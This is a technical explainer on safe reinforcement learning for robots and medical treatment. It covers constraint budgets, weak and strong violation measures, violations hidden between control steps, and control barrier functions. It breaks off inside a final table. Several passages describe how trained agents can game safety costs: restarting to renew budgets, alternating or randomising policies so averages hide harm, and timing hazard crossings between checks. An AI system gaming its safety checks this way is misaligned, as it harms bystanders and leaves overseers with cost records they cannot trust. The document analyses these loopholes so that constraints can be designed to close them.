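The method requires rewards that are never negative, because losing part of a negative total helps the agent. If the agent expects a total of $-20$ from now on, losing a quarter of it improves the total by 5. Chane-Sane and colleagues treat this requirement as a simplification, since adding a constant can make any reward with a lower limit non-negative. But the constant also changes the penalty for a violation. With a discount factor of 0.99, adding 1 to every step's reward raises the value of continuing by about 100, so the agent loses about 25 more for a violation at the 0.25 maximum.

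Some violations can go unpenalized even when rewards are non-negative. If the delivery robot earns reward only for parcels, it has no future reward to lose after its last delivery, so it could crowd pedestrians all the way back to the depot without a penalty.

Chane-Sane and colleagues tested the method on Solo-12, a four-legged robot, with more than 60 constraint terms. In simulation on flat ground, it earned a reward of 683 and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. An existing constrained method earned 593 and exceeded the limit 8% of the time. A version that ended all future reward at any violation, as Sun and colleagues did, earned nothing. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that an untrained robot always violates some constraint and so never receives any reward to learn from. This version apparently lacked the memory that Sun and colleagues had added, so it wasn't a full test of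 their method.

On the physical robot, the method got over stairs, a slope and a platform in 79% of attempts, and again exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. This violation rate results from training rather than from a budget set in advance, so a designer who wants to allow violations on exactly 2.5% of steps has to find suitable maximum probabilities by trial and error.

### A new budget at every reset

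A per-episode budget resets at the start of each episode. If the designer shortens the episodes but keeps the budget at 25, the robot may do more harm in the same operating time. The figures below are for 100,000 steps.

| Steps per episode | Episodes | Violations allowed | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 2,500 | 2.5% |
| 250 | 400 | 10,000 | 10% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 25,000 | 25% |
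| 25 | 4,000 | 100,000 | 100% |

Reducing the budget in proportion to the episode length fixes this when the length is constant, but doesn't help when the robot can end episodes early. In the crash example, the average cost per episode was within budget only because more than half of the episodes lasted a single step.

Standard training counts only the reward from the current episode, so the agent has no reason to restart just to get a new budget. An operator can create such a reason by choosing the policy that makes the most deliveries per day. Suppose violations speed up deliveries and a restart takes 25 steps. A robot that uses its whole budget in the first 25 steps and then restarts would violate the constraint on half of all steps, yet stay within budget in every episode.

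One remedy is to limit cost over operating time instead of per episode. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) considers a single unbroken run with a limit on the long-run average cost, so no reset can renew the budget. It proves that the total excess cost over $T$ steps grows no faster than about $\sqrt{T}$, so the average excess per step shrinks towards zero. But an average limit still allows low costs in one part of the run to offset high costs in another.

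Carrying unused budget from one episode to the next has the same weakness. After ten episodes without a violation, the robot could commit 275 in the eleventh.

### Offsetting a dangerous episode with a cautious one

Researchers often allow this kind of offsetting when they measure how safely an algorithm learns. Let $J_k$ be the expected cost of the policy that the agent uses in episode $k$, and $d$ the budget. The weak measure of violation adds up the differences, including negative ones, while the strong measure counts only the excesses:

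$$\text{weak} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (J_k - d), \qquad \text{strong} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\{0,\, J_k - d\}$$

Suppose the delivery robot alternates each episode between a policy with no violations and one with 50, and the budget is 25 per episode. After 1,000 episodes, the weak measure is zero and the strong measure is 12,500. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) calls this effect "error cancellations" and points out that a limit on the strong measure also limits the weak one, but not the other way round.

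Algorithms that use a Lagrange multiplier can easily alternate like this, because a small change in the multiplier can switch the robot between constant violations and none. The multiplier rises until the violations stop, then falls until they return. The average over many episodes can settle at 25 even though no single policy averages 25.

Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, observed these swings in small random problems where reward and safety conflicted. The standard algorithm kept violating the constraint for as long as it ran. Changing its learning rate altered the speed of the swings but not their size. They damped the swings by rewarding the agent for some randomness in its actions and by pulling the multiplier towards zero. Their algorithm scored worse than the standard one on the weak measure but better on the strong one.

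Swings during training do no direct harm if the agent learns in a simulator, but they still affect which policy the designer ends up with. If the robot keeps alternating, the final policy might be the one with 50 violations. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) therefore proves guarantees for the final policy itself, including in problems with too many states to list individually.

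According to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026), learning a final policy with no violation takes about $H^2/\zeta^2$ times as many episodes as learning one with a small violation. Here $H$ is the episode length and $\zeta$ reflects how far below the budget a policy can stay. If episodes last 1,000 steps, the budget is 25 violations and the safest policy averages 5, that factor is 2,500, ignoring constants and logarithms.

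### Limiting the strong measure

Efroni and colleagues proved that an algorithm based on linear programming can keep the strong measure to about $\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ episodes. Linear programming becomes impractical in large problems, so later work looked for similar guarantees with a Lagrange multiplier. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) achieved $\sqrt{K}$ with a method that was slow to compute. The damped algorithm from 2024 was more efficient but had a weaker bound of $K^{0.93}$. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) then achieved $\sqrt{K}$ with an efficient method.

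Running 100 times as many episodes lowers the bound on the average excess per episode by 90% if the total excess is bounded by $\sqrt{K}$, but by only 28% if it is bounded by $K^{0.93}$.

*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) presents FlexDOME, an algorithm that keeps total violation nearly constant however many episodes there are. FlexDOME aims for a cost below the real budget by a margin that shrinks as it learns. The margin shrinks slowly enough to cover the learning error in each later episode, halving only when the number of episodes grows 64-fold. As a result, the algorithm approaches the best reward more slowly. In tests on problems with 20 states, FlexDOME had almost no violations, while two competing algorithms kept accumulating them. However, the tests used a margin 100,000 times smaller than the theoretical one,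 because the theoretical margin would have made the agent too cautious.

### Staying within budget in every episode

Some algorithms keep the expected cost within budget in every episode, with high probability. They usually need to start with a policy known to be safe, because an agent without any information about its environment can't identify which actions are dangerous.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, add a margin for uncertainty to every cost estimate. The agent may use a new policy only if this pessimistic estimate is within budget. At first, no new policy might qualify, so the agent gathers data by following a policy already known to be within budget. If that known policy averages 5 violations and the budget is 25, the agent switches to a new policy once the pessimistic estimate for the known one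 falls below 15.

Learning is much slower when the known policy barely meets the budget. The main term in the bound on lost reward is divided by the gap between the budget and that policy's cost, so with a budget of 25 violations, the term is 20 times larger if the policy averages 24 violations instead of 5. Yu and colleagues reduced the loss in long episodes by estimating uncertainty more precisely. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) extended the guarantee to some problems with very large numbers of states.

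When no safe policy is known in advance, Liu and colleagues bound the total violation, but they add up the signed differences before discarding a negative total, so cautious episodes can still offset dangerous ones. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) first learn a safe policy, which limits the total violation to a constant, and then continue from there.

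### A coin toss that hides the same harm

Even the strong measure uses only the expected cost of each episode. Suppose the robot chooses between its two policies by tossing a coin at the start of each episode instead of alternating. Its expected cost is now 25 in every episode, so the strong measure falls from 12,500 to zero, even though pedestrians still face 50 violations in about half of the episodes.

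*Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) uses this kind of change to obtain a guarantee without cancellation. Its original algorithm alternates among several policies, and the modified one picks among them at random. The definition allows this, but it doesn't make the individual policies safer.

Limits on individual steps can prevent other kinds of offsetting. Li and colleagues also allow a separate limit on the expected cost at each time step. With a limit of 0.025 at every step, the robot couldn't concentrate its violations at the end of an episode, although it could still toss the coin if both policies spread their violations evenly. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, have the agent learn which actions are safe, and prove that total violation grows no faster than about $\sqrt{K}$.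 Their approach suits hazards the designer wants to rule out altogether, but not a robot that is allowed to crowd pedestrians on 2.5% of its steps.

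## Violations that occur between control steps

Even a limit on the cost of every time step leaves the time between steps unconstrained. At the start of each control step, a digital controller reads its sensors and chooses an input, such as a motor command, which it holds constant until the next reading (a zero-order hold). A robot can break a constraint just after one reading and be back within it before the next, which is called an inter-sample violation. The violation adds nothing to the computed cost, because that cost depends only on the state at the readings.

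### A hazard strip narrower than one step

Suppose a small robot drives at 2 m/s and its controller checks its position every 0.1 seconds, so it travels 0.2 m between checks. The robot must not enter a 0.15 m wide strip of floor that lies across its path. For simplicity, we treat the robot as a point.

If the robot reaches the strip at a random moment in the control cycle, a check falls inside the strip with probability $0.15/0.2$, or 75%. In the other 25% of crossings, the recorded cost is zero. For a strip of width $w$, a speed $v$ and a control step of $T$ seconds, the probability of an unseen crossing is

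$$\max\left\{0,\; 1 - \frac{w}{vT}\right\}$$

A robot that can choose its timing can cross the strip undetected every time. It only has to be within 0.05 m of the strip at the last check before it enters, so that it has left by the next check. This requires shifting its position by at most 0.075 m, which it can do by changing its speed by 2% over the previous two seconds.

Imprecise control makes this less reliable. If the robot aims for the middle of that 0.05 m window and its position error has a standard deviation of 0.025 m, it crosses unseen about 68% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.05 m, this falls to 38%, still above the 25% for random timing.

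With random timing, the average recorded cost is accurate for some kinds of harm. The robot spends 0.075 seconds in the strip, or 0.75 control steps, and its average recorded cost is also 0.75. If the strip is a hot surface that damages the wheels in proportion to contact time, the errors cancel out over many crossings. But if it is a cycle lane where every crossing risks a collision, a quarter of the crossings go unrecorded.

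Timing matters much less when the hazard is wide. Suppose 0.9 m of the delivery robot's path is too close to a pedestrian. At 2 m/s with ten checks per second, the robot records 4.5 violating steps on average, and perfect timing only reduces this to 4. Large errors come from hazards that the robot can pass in about one control step or less.

### Why training can favour hidden crossings

The learning algorithm receives zero cost whether the agent crosses the strip between checks or goes around it, so the cost critic learns to predict zero for both. Raising the Lagrange multiplier doesn't help, since it only multiplies that zero. Collecting more training data with the same checks wouldn't help either.

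Crossings that coincide with a check incur a cost, so training can push the robot towards crossing between checks instead. Suppose crossing the strip earns 1 more unit of reward than going round it, and the multiplier is 2. If the robot's timing is random, the average penalty is 1.5, so crossing is worth 0.5 less than the detour. If the robot always crosses between checks, there is no penalty, and crossing is worth 1 more than the detour. If some approach speeds happen to incur less cost than others, training makes those speeds more common.

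Even if the robot can't control its timing, it can lower the average recorded cost of a crossing by moving faster. That cost is $w/(vT)$, so doubling the speed halves it. In this example, crossing at random moments becomes worthwhile above 3 m/s, where the average penalty falls below 1. If the strip is a cycle lane, the constraint gives the robot an incentive to cross it faster, which might make a collision worse.

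Hidden crossings also don't count toward the limit, so with a limit of 25, the robot can commit 25 recorded violations and any number of hidden ones.

### How deep a hidden violation can be

A designer can limit the size of a hidden violation without knowing the robot's exact path. Let $h(t)$ be the safety margin at time $t$, such as the distance to a forbidden area. The margin is negative while the robot is inside that area. Suppose it is zero or positive at two consecutive checks, at times 0 and $T$.

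First assume that the margin changes at a rate of at most $L$. Starting from a non-negative value at time 0, it can have fallen no lower than $-Lt$ by time $t$. It must also be non-negative again at time $T$, so it can't be lower than $-L(T-t)$. Both limits apply, which gives

$$h(t) \ge -L \min\{t,\, T-t\} \ge -\frac{LT}{2}$$

The worst case is a robot that heads straight into the forbidden area for half the control step, then instantly reverses and heads out. At 2 m/s with a control step of 0.1 seconds, it gets 0.1 m inside. In the strip example, the deepest point is 0.075 m from either edge, which is within this bound. If the hazard also moves, $L$ must include its speed. For a pedestrian walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s, $L$ is 3.5 m/s and the bound is 0.175 m.

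Real robots can't reverse instantly, so a limit on acceleration gives a tighter bound. Assume that the second derivative of the margin is at most $M$, and define

$$p(t) = h(t) + \frac{M}{2}\,t(T-t)$$

The second derivative of $p$ is $h''(t) - M$, which is never positive. The graph of $p$ therefore never falls below the straight line between its endpoints. At both endpoints the added term is zero, so $p$ equals the margin there and is non-negative. It follows that $p(t) \ge 0$ throughout the interval, and so

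$$h(t) \ge -\frac{M}{2}\,t(T-t) \ge -\frac{MT^2}{8}$$

Suppose the robot drives straight at the edge of a wide forbidden area and can accelerate or brake at up to 4 m/s². The deepest hidden violation is then $4 \times 0.1^2 / 8 = 0.005$ m, or 5 mm. The robot reaches that depth only if it arrives at the edge at 0.2 m/s and accelerates backwards for the whole 0.1 s control step. At 2 m/s it would take half a second to stop, so it would still be inside the area at several checks.

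The second bound fails for the strip if the margin is the distance to the nearest edge. At the middle of the strip, that distance abruptly switches from falling to rising, although the robot's speed doesn't change, so no finite $M$ exists at that point.

A smoother definition of the margin avoids this. Let $x$ be the robot's distance from the middle of the strip, and let the margin be $x^2 - 0.075^2$, which is negative only when the robot is inside. At a constant speed $v$, the margin's second derivative is $2v^2$, or 8. The bound is therefore $8 \times 0.1^2/8 = 0.01$ m². The margin falls only 0.0056 m² below zero at the middle of the strip, so the bound correctly allows a hidden crossing. It rules out a hidden crossing for any strip wider than 0.2 m, the distance the robot travels between checks.

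The same bounds apply to quantities other than distance. Suppose a patient's blood lactate must stay below 8.5 mmol/L and can change by at most 1 mmol/L per hour. If clinicians measure it every four hours, $LT/2$ is 2 mmol/L, so lactate could reach almost 10.5 mmol/L between two acceptable readings.

Neither bound limits how often hidden violations happen. The robot could go 5 mm over the line in every other control step, turn back towards it in the steps between, and still record no cost. This would hardly matter if the line were a metre from a pedestrian, but if the line were a wall, the robot would hit it every 0.2 seconds.

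### What a shorter control step changes

Halving the control step halves the first bound and quarters the second. The table is for the same robot, which moves at up to 2 m/s and accelerates at up to 4 m/s².

| Control step | Deepest violation, from speed limit | Deepest violation at a wide hazard, from acceleration limit | Widest strip crossed unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 100 mm | 5 mm | 200 mm |
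| 0.05 s | 50 mm | 1.25 mm | 100 mm |
| 0.02 s | 20 mm | 0.2 mm | 40 mm |
| 0.01 s | 10 mm | 0.05 mm | 20 mm |

A shorter control step can make the other temporal loopholes worse. With a discount factor of 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, which is 10 seconds at a control step of 0.1 seconds but only 1 second at 0.01. Keeping the same horizon in seconds requires raising the discount factor to about 0.999, which adds noise and slows learning. A 1,000-step episode also ends after 10 seconds instead of 100. A limit of 25 violating steps, however, becomes stricter, allowing 0.25 seconds of violations instead of 2.5.

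### Frame skipping in simulators

A simulator usually runs several physics steps for each of the agent's control steps. It applies the same action at every physics step, a practice called frame skipping, and then returns one observation, one reward and one cost.

Safety-Gymnasium's documentation gives a default of ten physics steps per environment step. In the sample code from its *Basic Usage*, each call to the step function returns a single cost, which the code adds to the episode's total. OmniSafe's *Safety Gymnasium Environment* likewise describes the cost as the amount returned after the previous action. The simulator evaluates this cost only after the last physics step, not for the nine states it calculates before that.

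Evaluating the cost only at control steps makes almost no difference for many of Safety Gym's hazards. With a physics step of 0.002 seconds, the simulator evaluates the cost every 0.02 seconds, and a robot moving at 2 m/s covers 0.04 m in that time. The default hazard is a circle with a radius of 0.3 m. If the robot drives in a straight line and enters and leaves the circle between two evaluations, it can get at most 0.7 mm inside. With evaluations every 0.1 seconds, it could get 17 mm inside.

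Brief contacts are easier to miss. A robot could bounce off a fixed pillar and lose contact before the next evaluation, leaving a recorded cost of zero. Safety Gym is less likely to miss brief contacts with its movable vases, because by default it records a cost when the robot touches a vase or when a vase is moving. If a vase is still sliding at the next evaluation, a cost is recorded even though the contact has ended.

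Safety-Gymnasium can also draw the number of physics steps at random from a binomial distribution, although the default settings always give ten. A small amount of randomness does little to stop a robot from planning hidden crossings. Suppose physics steps in the strip example last 0.01 seconds, and each of the ten happens with probability 0.9. A robot right at the edge of the strip when a control step begins needs at least eight physics steps to get across, and it gets them 93% of the time.

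Evaluating the cost after every physics step would work better. The robot would move only 0.02 m between evaluations, so at least one would catch it inside a strip 0.15 m wide. If the designer adds up the ten costs in each control step, the budget must be ten times larger. Taking the highest of the ten keeps the cost of each control step at 0 or 1, but a crossing then adds 1 to the recorded cost if it falls within a single control step and 2 if it spans two. The robot could still halve its recorded cost by timing its crossings to fall within one control step, but it could not reduce it to zero.

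Simulators that advance the state in one jump per action have no intermediate states to evaluate, so the designer has to estimate the path between the states before and after each action.

### When holding an input causes the violation

Checking constraints only at control steps can hide violations. A zero-order hold, which keeps each action constant between steps, can also cause them, because the robot keeps acting on old information. If a controller brakes harder as an obstacle gets nearer but updates only every 0.1 seconds, it brakes slightly late because it sets the force using an earlier position.

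Bahati, Ong and Ames (2023) study this effect in *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* for controllers that would be safe if they could react continuously. They show that the state can drift from the last reading by at most its maximum rate of change times the control step, which is 0.2 m for the robot at 2 m/s. They also prove that, under some conditions on the system, fast enough sampling can keep the resulting violations as small as the designer likes, though small violations may remain at any sampling rate.

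Bahati and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated car that tries to reach 22 m/s while following another car at about 14 m/s. A safety controller overrides the car's acceleration to keep a safe distance. When the car starts exactly at the safety limit, it violates that limit at every sampling frequency they show. They then adjust the controller to prevent these violations, which is one of several ways to guarantee safety between checks.

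The cost records a violation caused by a hold if the car is still too close at the next reading, but misses it if the car has recovered by then. A designer therefore can't treat the recorded violations as a full count of those caused by holds.

### Violations in experiments

In *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) point out that constraints in safe reinforcement learning usually apply to sampled states, not to the whole path between decisions. This matters in medicine because a patient's condition can worsen between assessments. They trained agents to treat sepsis in a simulator built from one patient's records, with at most eight interventions. Some agents could choose when to intervene, while others had to intervene at equal intervals.

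Agents trained with the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues stayed safe in 100% of test runs when they could choose when to intervene, compared with 0.6% when they intervened at equal intervals. Choosing the times wasn't enough on its own. Agents trained with TRPO, a method that ignores constraints, could also choose but were safe in only 3.2% of runs. The results don't separate violations that began and ended between interventions from those still present at the next one. The difference between 0.6% and 100% also isn't a measure of hidden violations, because an agent that intervenes at better times may treat the patient better.

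Robotics experiments link violations more directly to discrete time steps. In *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train teams of simulated robots to reach their goals without colliding. A learned planner gives each robot a nearby target every eight time steps, and a fixed controller adjusts the robot's motion at every step to keep it away from obstacles and other robots. Guo and colleagues prove that no robot breaks a constraint if the controller acts continuously and certain other assumptions hold.

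In the experiments, between 98.58% and 99.87% of robots stayed safe for a whole run, depending on the task. The lowest figure came from a task with 128-step episodes. If the risk stayed constant over time, about 11% of robots in that task would commit a violation within 1,000 steps.

Guo and colleagues attribute the remaining violations, under 2%, to four causes. One is discrete-time integration, which lets a robot drift slightly past a constraint during each step. The others are that the controller accounts for only the nearest few robots and obstacles, relies on imperfect observations of them, and sometimes has too many constraints to satisfy them all exactly. The paper doesn't estimate how much each cause contributes, so discrete steps could account for nearly all of these violations or almost none.

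One comparison suggests that step length only partly explains the violations. In a task where a team of robots had to form a line, 3.1% of robots became unsafe when Guo and colleagues used the fixed controller alone. Adding the learned planner reduced this to 0.3%. The planner probably sends robots into fewer crowded situations, where all four causes are more likely to matter.

These figures also leave out violations between time steps, because Guo and colleagues define safety only at the steps themselves. A robot that touched an obstacle and moved away between two steps would count as safe. Repeating the tests with a shorter time step would help separate the causes. It would reduce the drift from discrete integration, but the controller would still ignore all but the nearest robots and obstacles.

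## Guaranteeing safety between checks

A robot that moves at up to 2 m/s and checks its position every 0.1 seconds can get at most 0.1 m into a forbidden area and back out between checks. The designer can rule out these hidden violations by enlarging the area by 0.1 m on every side. If every check finds the robot outside the enlarged area, it never enters the original one. Engineers call this constraint tightening. The hard parts are working out how large the margin must be and making sure the robot can always stay outside the enlarged area.

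### Control barrier functions

Control engineers often approach this problem with a control barrier function. This is a safety margin $h$, zero or positive in safe states, combined with a limit on how quickly the controller may let it shrink. A common form is

$$\dot h \ge -\kappa h$$

where $\dot h$ is the margin's rate of change and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. Suppose that a robot sets its speed directly, $h$ is its distance from a forbidden area, and $\kappa$ is 1 per second. The robot may approach at 1 m/s from 1 m away and at 0.5 m/s from 0.5 m away, so it never arrives. A designer can add this condition to a trained agent as a safety filter. Whenever the agent's action breaks the condition, the filter substitutes the closest action that satisfies it.

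The function must leave at least one permitted action in every safe state. A function that depends only on distance fails this requirement if the robot controls only its motor force, because a robot moving at 2 m/s toward an obstacle 1 cm away can't brake in time.

The guarantee also assumes that the controller reacts continuously. If $\kappa$ is 20 per second and the robot updates its speed every 0.1 seconds, it may choose 2 m/s when it is 0.1 m from the forbidden area and be 0.1 m inside by the next update.

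### A buffer at the next check

Tan, Daş and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems*, replace the rate of change with a prediction. At each check, the controller predicts the margin at the next one. In the simplest version, it permits only actions for which

$$h_{\text{next}} \ge (1-a)\,h_{\text{now}} + \delta$$

where $a$ is between 0 and 1 and $\delta$ is a buffer. Suppose the margin changes by at most $L$ per second and the control step lasts $T$ seconds. If the margin is at least $LT$ at the end of a step, it can't have been negative during the step, because it could not have recovered in time. Tan and colleagues prove that a buffer of $\delta = LT$ keeps a system that starts safe within its constraint at all times, provided that a permitted action always exists. A system that starts outside the safe set returns to it after a finite number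 of steps.

For the robot that sets its own speed, the buffer is $2 \times 0.1 = 0.2$ m. With $a = 1$, the robot ends every step at least 0.2 m from the forbidden area. A lower $a$ makes the approach gentler but keeps the robot further away, because it can settle no closer than $\delta/a$, which is 0.4 m when $a = 0.5$.

The proof uses only the margin at the end of the step, so the buffer is 0.2 m, twice what is needed when both checks respect the enlarged area. Using only that margin makes the method suitable for constraints that depend on the action as well as the state, where the margin can jump as soon as the action changes. In one simulation, a vehicle on uneven ground tips over if it turns too sharply for its speed. The filter kept it upright on a route where the unfiltered controller rolled it over.

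Predicting a whole step also helps when actions take time to affect the margin. A motor force changes a robot's speed first and its position later, so the force doesn't appear in the rate of change of distance. An ordinary barrier condition based on distance therefore puts no limit on the force. The force changes the distance over a full control step, so the condition from Tan and colleagues includes the force.

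The prediction contains errors, so the designer has to add a bound on them to the buffer. With a standard fourth-order numerical method, that bound shrinks with the fifth power of the control step, so halving the step divides this part of the buffer by 32 but only halves $LT$.

In another of their simulations, an object that must not pass position 10 starts at a speed of 2, with a control step of 0.1 and a buffer of 0.01, far below the minimum of 0.2 that the proof requires. The object still stayed safe, largely because its acceleration was limited to 10. Between two checks, the margin can dip at most $10 \times 0.1^2/8 = 0.0125$ below the lower of the two checked values. The object could therefore have crossed the line by at most 0.0025, and a buffer of 0.0125 would have ruled out any crossing. When the designer knows the acceleration limit, a buffer based on speed can be far larger than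 necessary.

### Paying in space or in violations

Bahati and colleagues, who showed that fast sampling keeps violations small, also give a formula for how fast the sampling must be. The required rate depends on how deep a violation the designer will accept, the system's top speed, and how sharply the controller reacts to changes in the state. For a robot that approaches the forbidden area at speed $\kappa h$, up to 2 m/s, the formula guarantees a violation of at most 0.2 m with a control step of 0.1 seconds. In the example with $\kappa = 20$, the actual violation was 0.1 m.

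The designer can accept this slightly enlarged safe set or move the boundary 0.2 m inwards beforehand. Bahati and colleagues offer a third option: adding a push away from the boundary to every action. They prove that the system stays within the original safe set if the push is strong enough for the control step. For the same robot, the push must stop it 0.2 m short of the forbidden area.

The adjustment works only if the controller can affect the margin at the boundary. In the car-following simulation, the adjusted controller kept the car safe at high sampling rates, but violations still occurred at some lower rates.

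### How conservative the margins are

The figure of 0.2 m recurs because each calculation assumes that the robot moves at top speed in the worst direction for a whole control step. In *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021), Breeden, Garg and Panagou compare such calculations using two measures. The controller margin is how much a method tightens the condition on the action. The physical margin describes how much of the safe set the robot may be unable to enter.

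Their baseline has a controller margin of

$$\nu(T) = \frac{l_1 \Delta}{l_2}\left(e^{l_2 T} - 1\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the system's highest speed, and $l_1$ and $l_2$ describe how strongly the quantities in the barrier condition depend on the state. The margin is roughly $l_1 \Delta T$ for short control steps, so it grows in proportion to the step's length, but it grows exponentially for long steps.

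For the robot that sets its own speed, the formula reduces to $0.2\kappa$. With $\kappa = 1$, a robot 1 m from the forbidden area may approach it at only 0.8 m/s instead of 1 m/s. The robot must stop 0.2 m short, and raising $\kappa$ doesn't reduce this distance. A controller that predicted the robot's next position exactly could let it drive up to the edge.

A large controller margin can also require more than the motors can deliver, and the guarantee then no longer applies. Breeden and colleagues therefore develop three alternatives that reduce one or both margins. According to *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023), these build on either continuous-time or discrete-time barrier conditions and come in global forms, where the margin is the same everywhere, and local forms, where it depends on the current state.

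Local margins can be smaller than global ones. For example, suppose a robot controls its acceleration, is moving at 0.5 m/s and can accelerate at up to 4 m/s². It can travel at most 0.07 m in the next 0.1 seconds, but a global margin would still allow for 0.2 m. The local margin requires more calculation at each check, and the controller must know the current speed.

Sampling may account for only a small part of the total margin. In a numerical example from *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2023), increasing the sampling time tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1, raises the margin's magnitude by only 9%, from 31.98 to 34.84. The margin also has to cover outside disturbances, which don't shrink when the controller samples faster, so faster sampling would recover little space in this example.

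### Commands that arrive late

A command can also take effect late, because the controller needs time to process its sensor readings and calculate an action. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (Singletary, Chen and Ames, 2020) handles a known delay by storing the commands that have been issued but have not yet taken effect. The controller simulates the system forward through those commands to predict the state in which a new command will take effect, then chooses the command for that state. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and a control step of 0.1 seconds, it simulates three stored commands, during which a robot could travel 0.6 m.

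One method covers the time between checks by requiring the barrier condition to hold for every state the system could reach within one control step. Near the edge of the safe set, there may be no action that satisfies the condition for all of those states. If there is none, the system switches to a backup controller that can return it to a small safe region.

The method was tested on a simulated Segway that had to stay within 0.5 m of its starting point. With an ordinary barrier condition, the Segway stayed within the limit when the controller ran at 40 Hz, but not when it ran at 20 Hz or when the input was delayed by 30 milliseconds. The stricter condition kept it safe in these tests.

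The proof requires an accurate model, or at least a known limit on the prediction error, and a system that stays safe until the first command arrives. The robot can't use what it learns during the delay to change commands already sent, so the error limit must cover a pedestrian who suddenly turns towards the robot. Faster sampling doesn't remove this problem, because a robot moving at 2 m/s travels 6 cm during a 30-millisecond delay however often it checks its position.

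### When a second controller tracks the plan

In many robots, a learned policy chooses targets a few times a second and a faster controller steers the robot towards them. The robot never follows the target perfectly, so it can be unsafe even when the target is safe.

*Safe and Scalable Multi-Drone Payload Transport via CBF-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, So et al., 2026) trains such a policy for small drones that carry a load together on cables. Every 0.1 seconds, the policy chooses an acceleration for each drone, which the system converts into a target position. The theorem assumes that a drone is never more than $\varepsilon$ from its current target. Each constraint is tightened by $\varepsilon$ times the most it can change per unit of position error. If every target satisfies the tightened constraints, the drones satisfy the original ones at all times.

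The assumption is strict because each target stays fixed for a whole control step and then jumps. At 0.5 m/s, a drone's targets are 5 cm apart, so it can be 5 cm from its target even when it follows its route perfectly. Faster flight therefore needs a larger margin.

Choi and colleagues report a mean tracking error below 5.8 cm in all their hardware tests, but the theorem depends on the largest error, which is at least as large as the mean. In simulation, the constraint requires 18 cm between the centres of two drones. An allowance of 5.8 cm would raise this to 23.8 cm, but the real drones flew in a formation with 20 cm spacing. If the hardware tests used the same constraint, the theorem didn't cover that formation.

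The policy doesn't always satisfy even the original constraints. In simulated teams of five, 76.2% of drones met every constraint for a whole run. This fell to 61.4% when 5% of messages between drones were lost. The real drones still delivered their load in nearly every test, including one where two teams had to avoid each other, so the policy transfers well to real drones. But the tightening theorem can't explain their safety if the policy fails to meet the constraints.

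### Choosing when to check next

A fixed control step wastes checks when the robot is far from danger. The event-triggered controller from Bahati and colleagues keeps its current action until the barrier condition is about to fail, then calculates a new one. They prove that there is a minimum time between updates, so the controller never needs infinitely many updates in a finite period. The designer doesn't have to calculate that time, which helps because the constants in their formulas are hard to find. But something must monitor the state continuously, and a digital sensor's readings also have gaps.

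Self-triggered control avoids continuous monitoring by using each check to calculate when the next one is due. Tan and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Yang, Belta and Tron that applied this idea to barrier functions. In a simple version, the robot travels at 2 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s², so it needs 0.5 seconds and 0.5 m to stop. A pedestrian 10 m away may walk towards it at up to 1.5 m/s. The pedestrian could cover 0.75 m while the robot brakes, so braking must begin by the time they are 1.25 m apart. They close the remaining 8.75 m at 3.5 m/s at most, so the next check can wait 2.5 seconds.

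With a fixed control step of 0.1 seconds, the robot would have made 25 checks in that time. The permitted wait shrinks towards zero as the pedestrian gets closer, so the robot has to slow down before the wait becomes shorter than the time between its sensor readings. The rule also works only if the robot has seen everyone who could get in its way. A child who steps out of a doorway 2 m away could be in front of the robot long before the next check.

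### A safety limit for a whole course of treatment

Clinicians can't examine a patient ten times a second, so the choice of when to check matters more in medicine. Wang and colleagues allow at most $K$ interventions and require that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the patient stays within the safety limit throughout treatment, including between interventions.

They convert it into a stricter condition at each intervention. Let $g$ be a safety signal that is positive in unsafe states, and $\tau$ the time until the next intervention. The condition is

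$$g(x_k) + L_g\left(\frac{e^{\rho\tau}-1}{\rho}\,b + c\,e^{\rho\tau}\,\overline{W}\right) \le 0$$

The expression in brackets bounds how far the patient's condition can move before the next intervention, and $L_g$ converts that movement into a change in the safety signal. The constant $b$ bounds the initial drift, and $\rho$ bounds the rate at which it grows. $\overline{W}$ allows for unpredictable disturbances, and $c$ describes their effect.

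The allowance needed for drift grows exponentially with the gap between checks. With $\rho = 0.1$ per hour, the drift term is 4.9 times $b$ for a 4-hour gap and 356 times $b$ for a 36-hour gap, so a gap nine times as long needs an allowance about 72 times as large.

The theorem gives three ways to choose $\overline{W}$, depending on what the designer knows. Suppose there are eight interventions and the acceptable probability of a violation is 5%. In each interval, the disturbance may exceed the allowance or the policy may break the tightened condition, so there are 16 possible failures. Dividing 5% equally among them gives $\varepsilon = 0.3125\%$ for each. The last column assumes that the total disturbance $W$ in an interval has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and that $\sigma$ is also 0.5.

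| What the designer knows | Allowance | Example |
|---|---|---|
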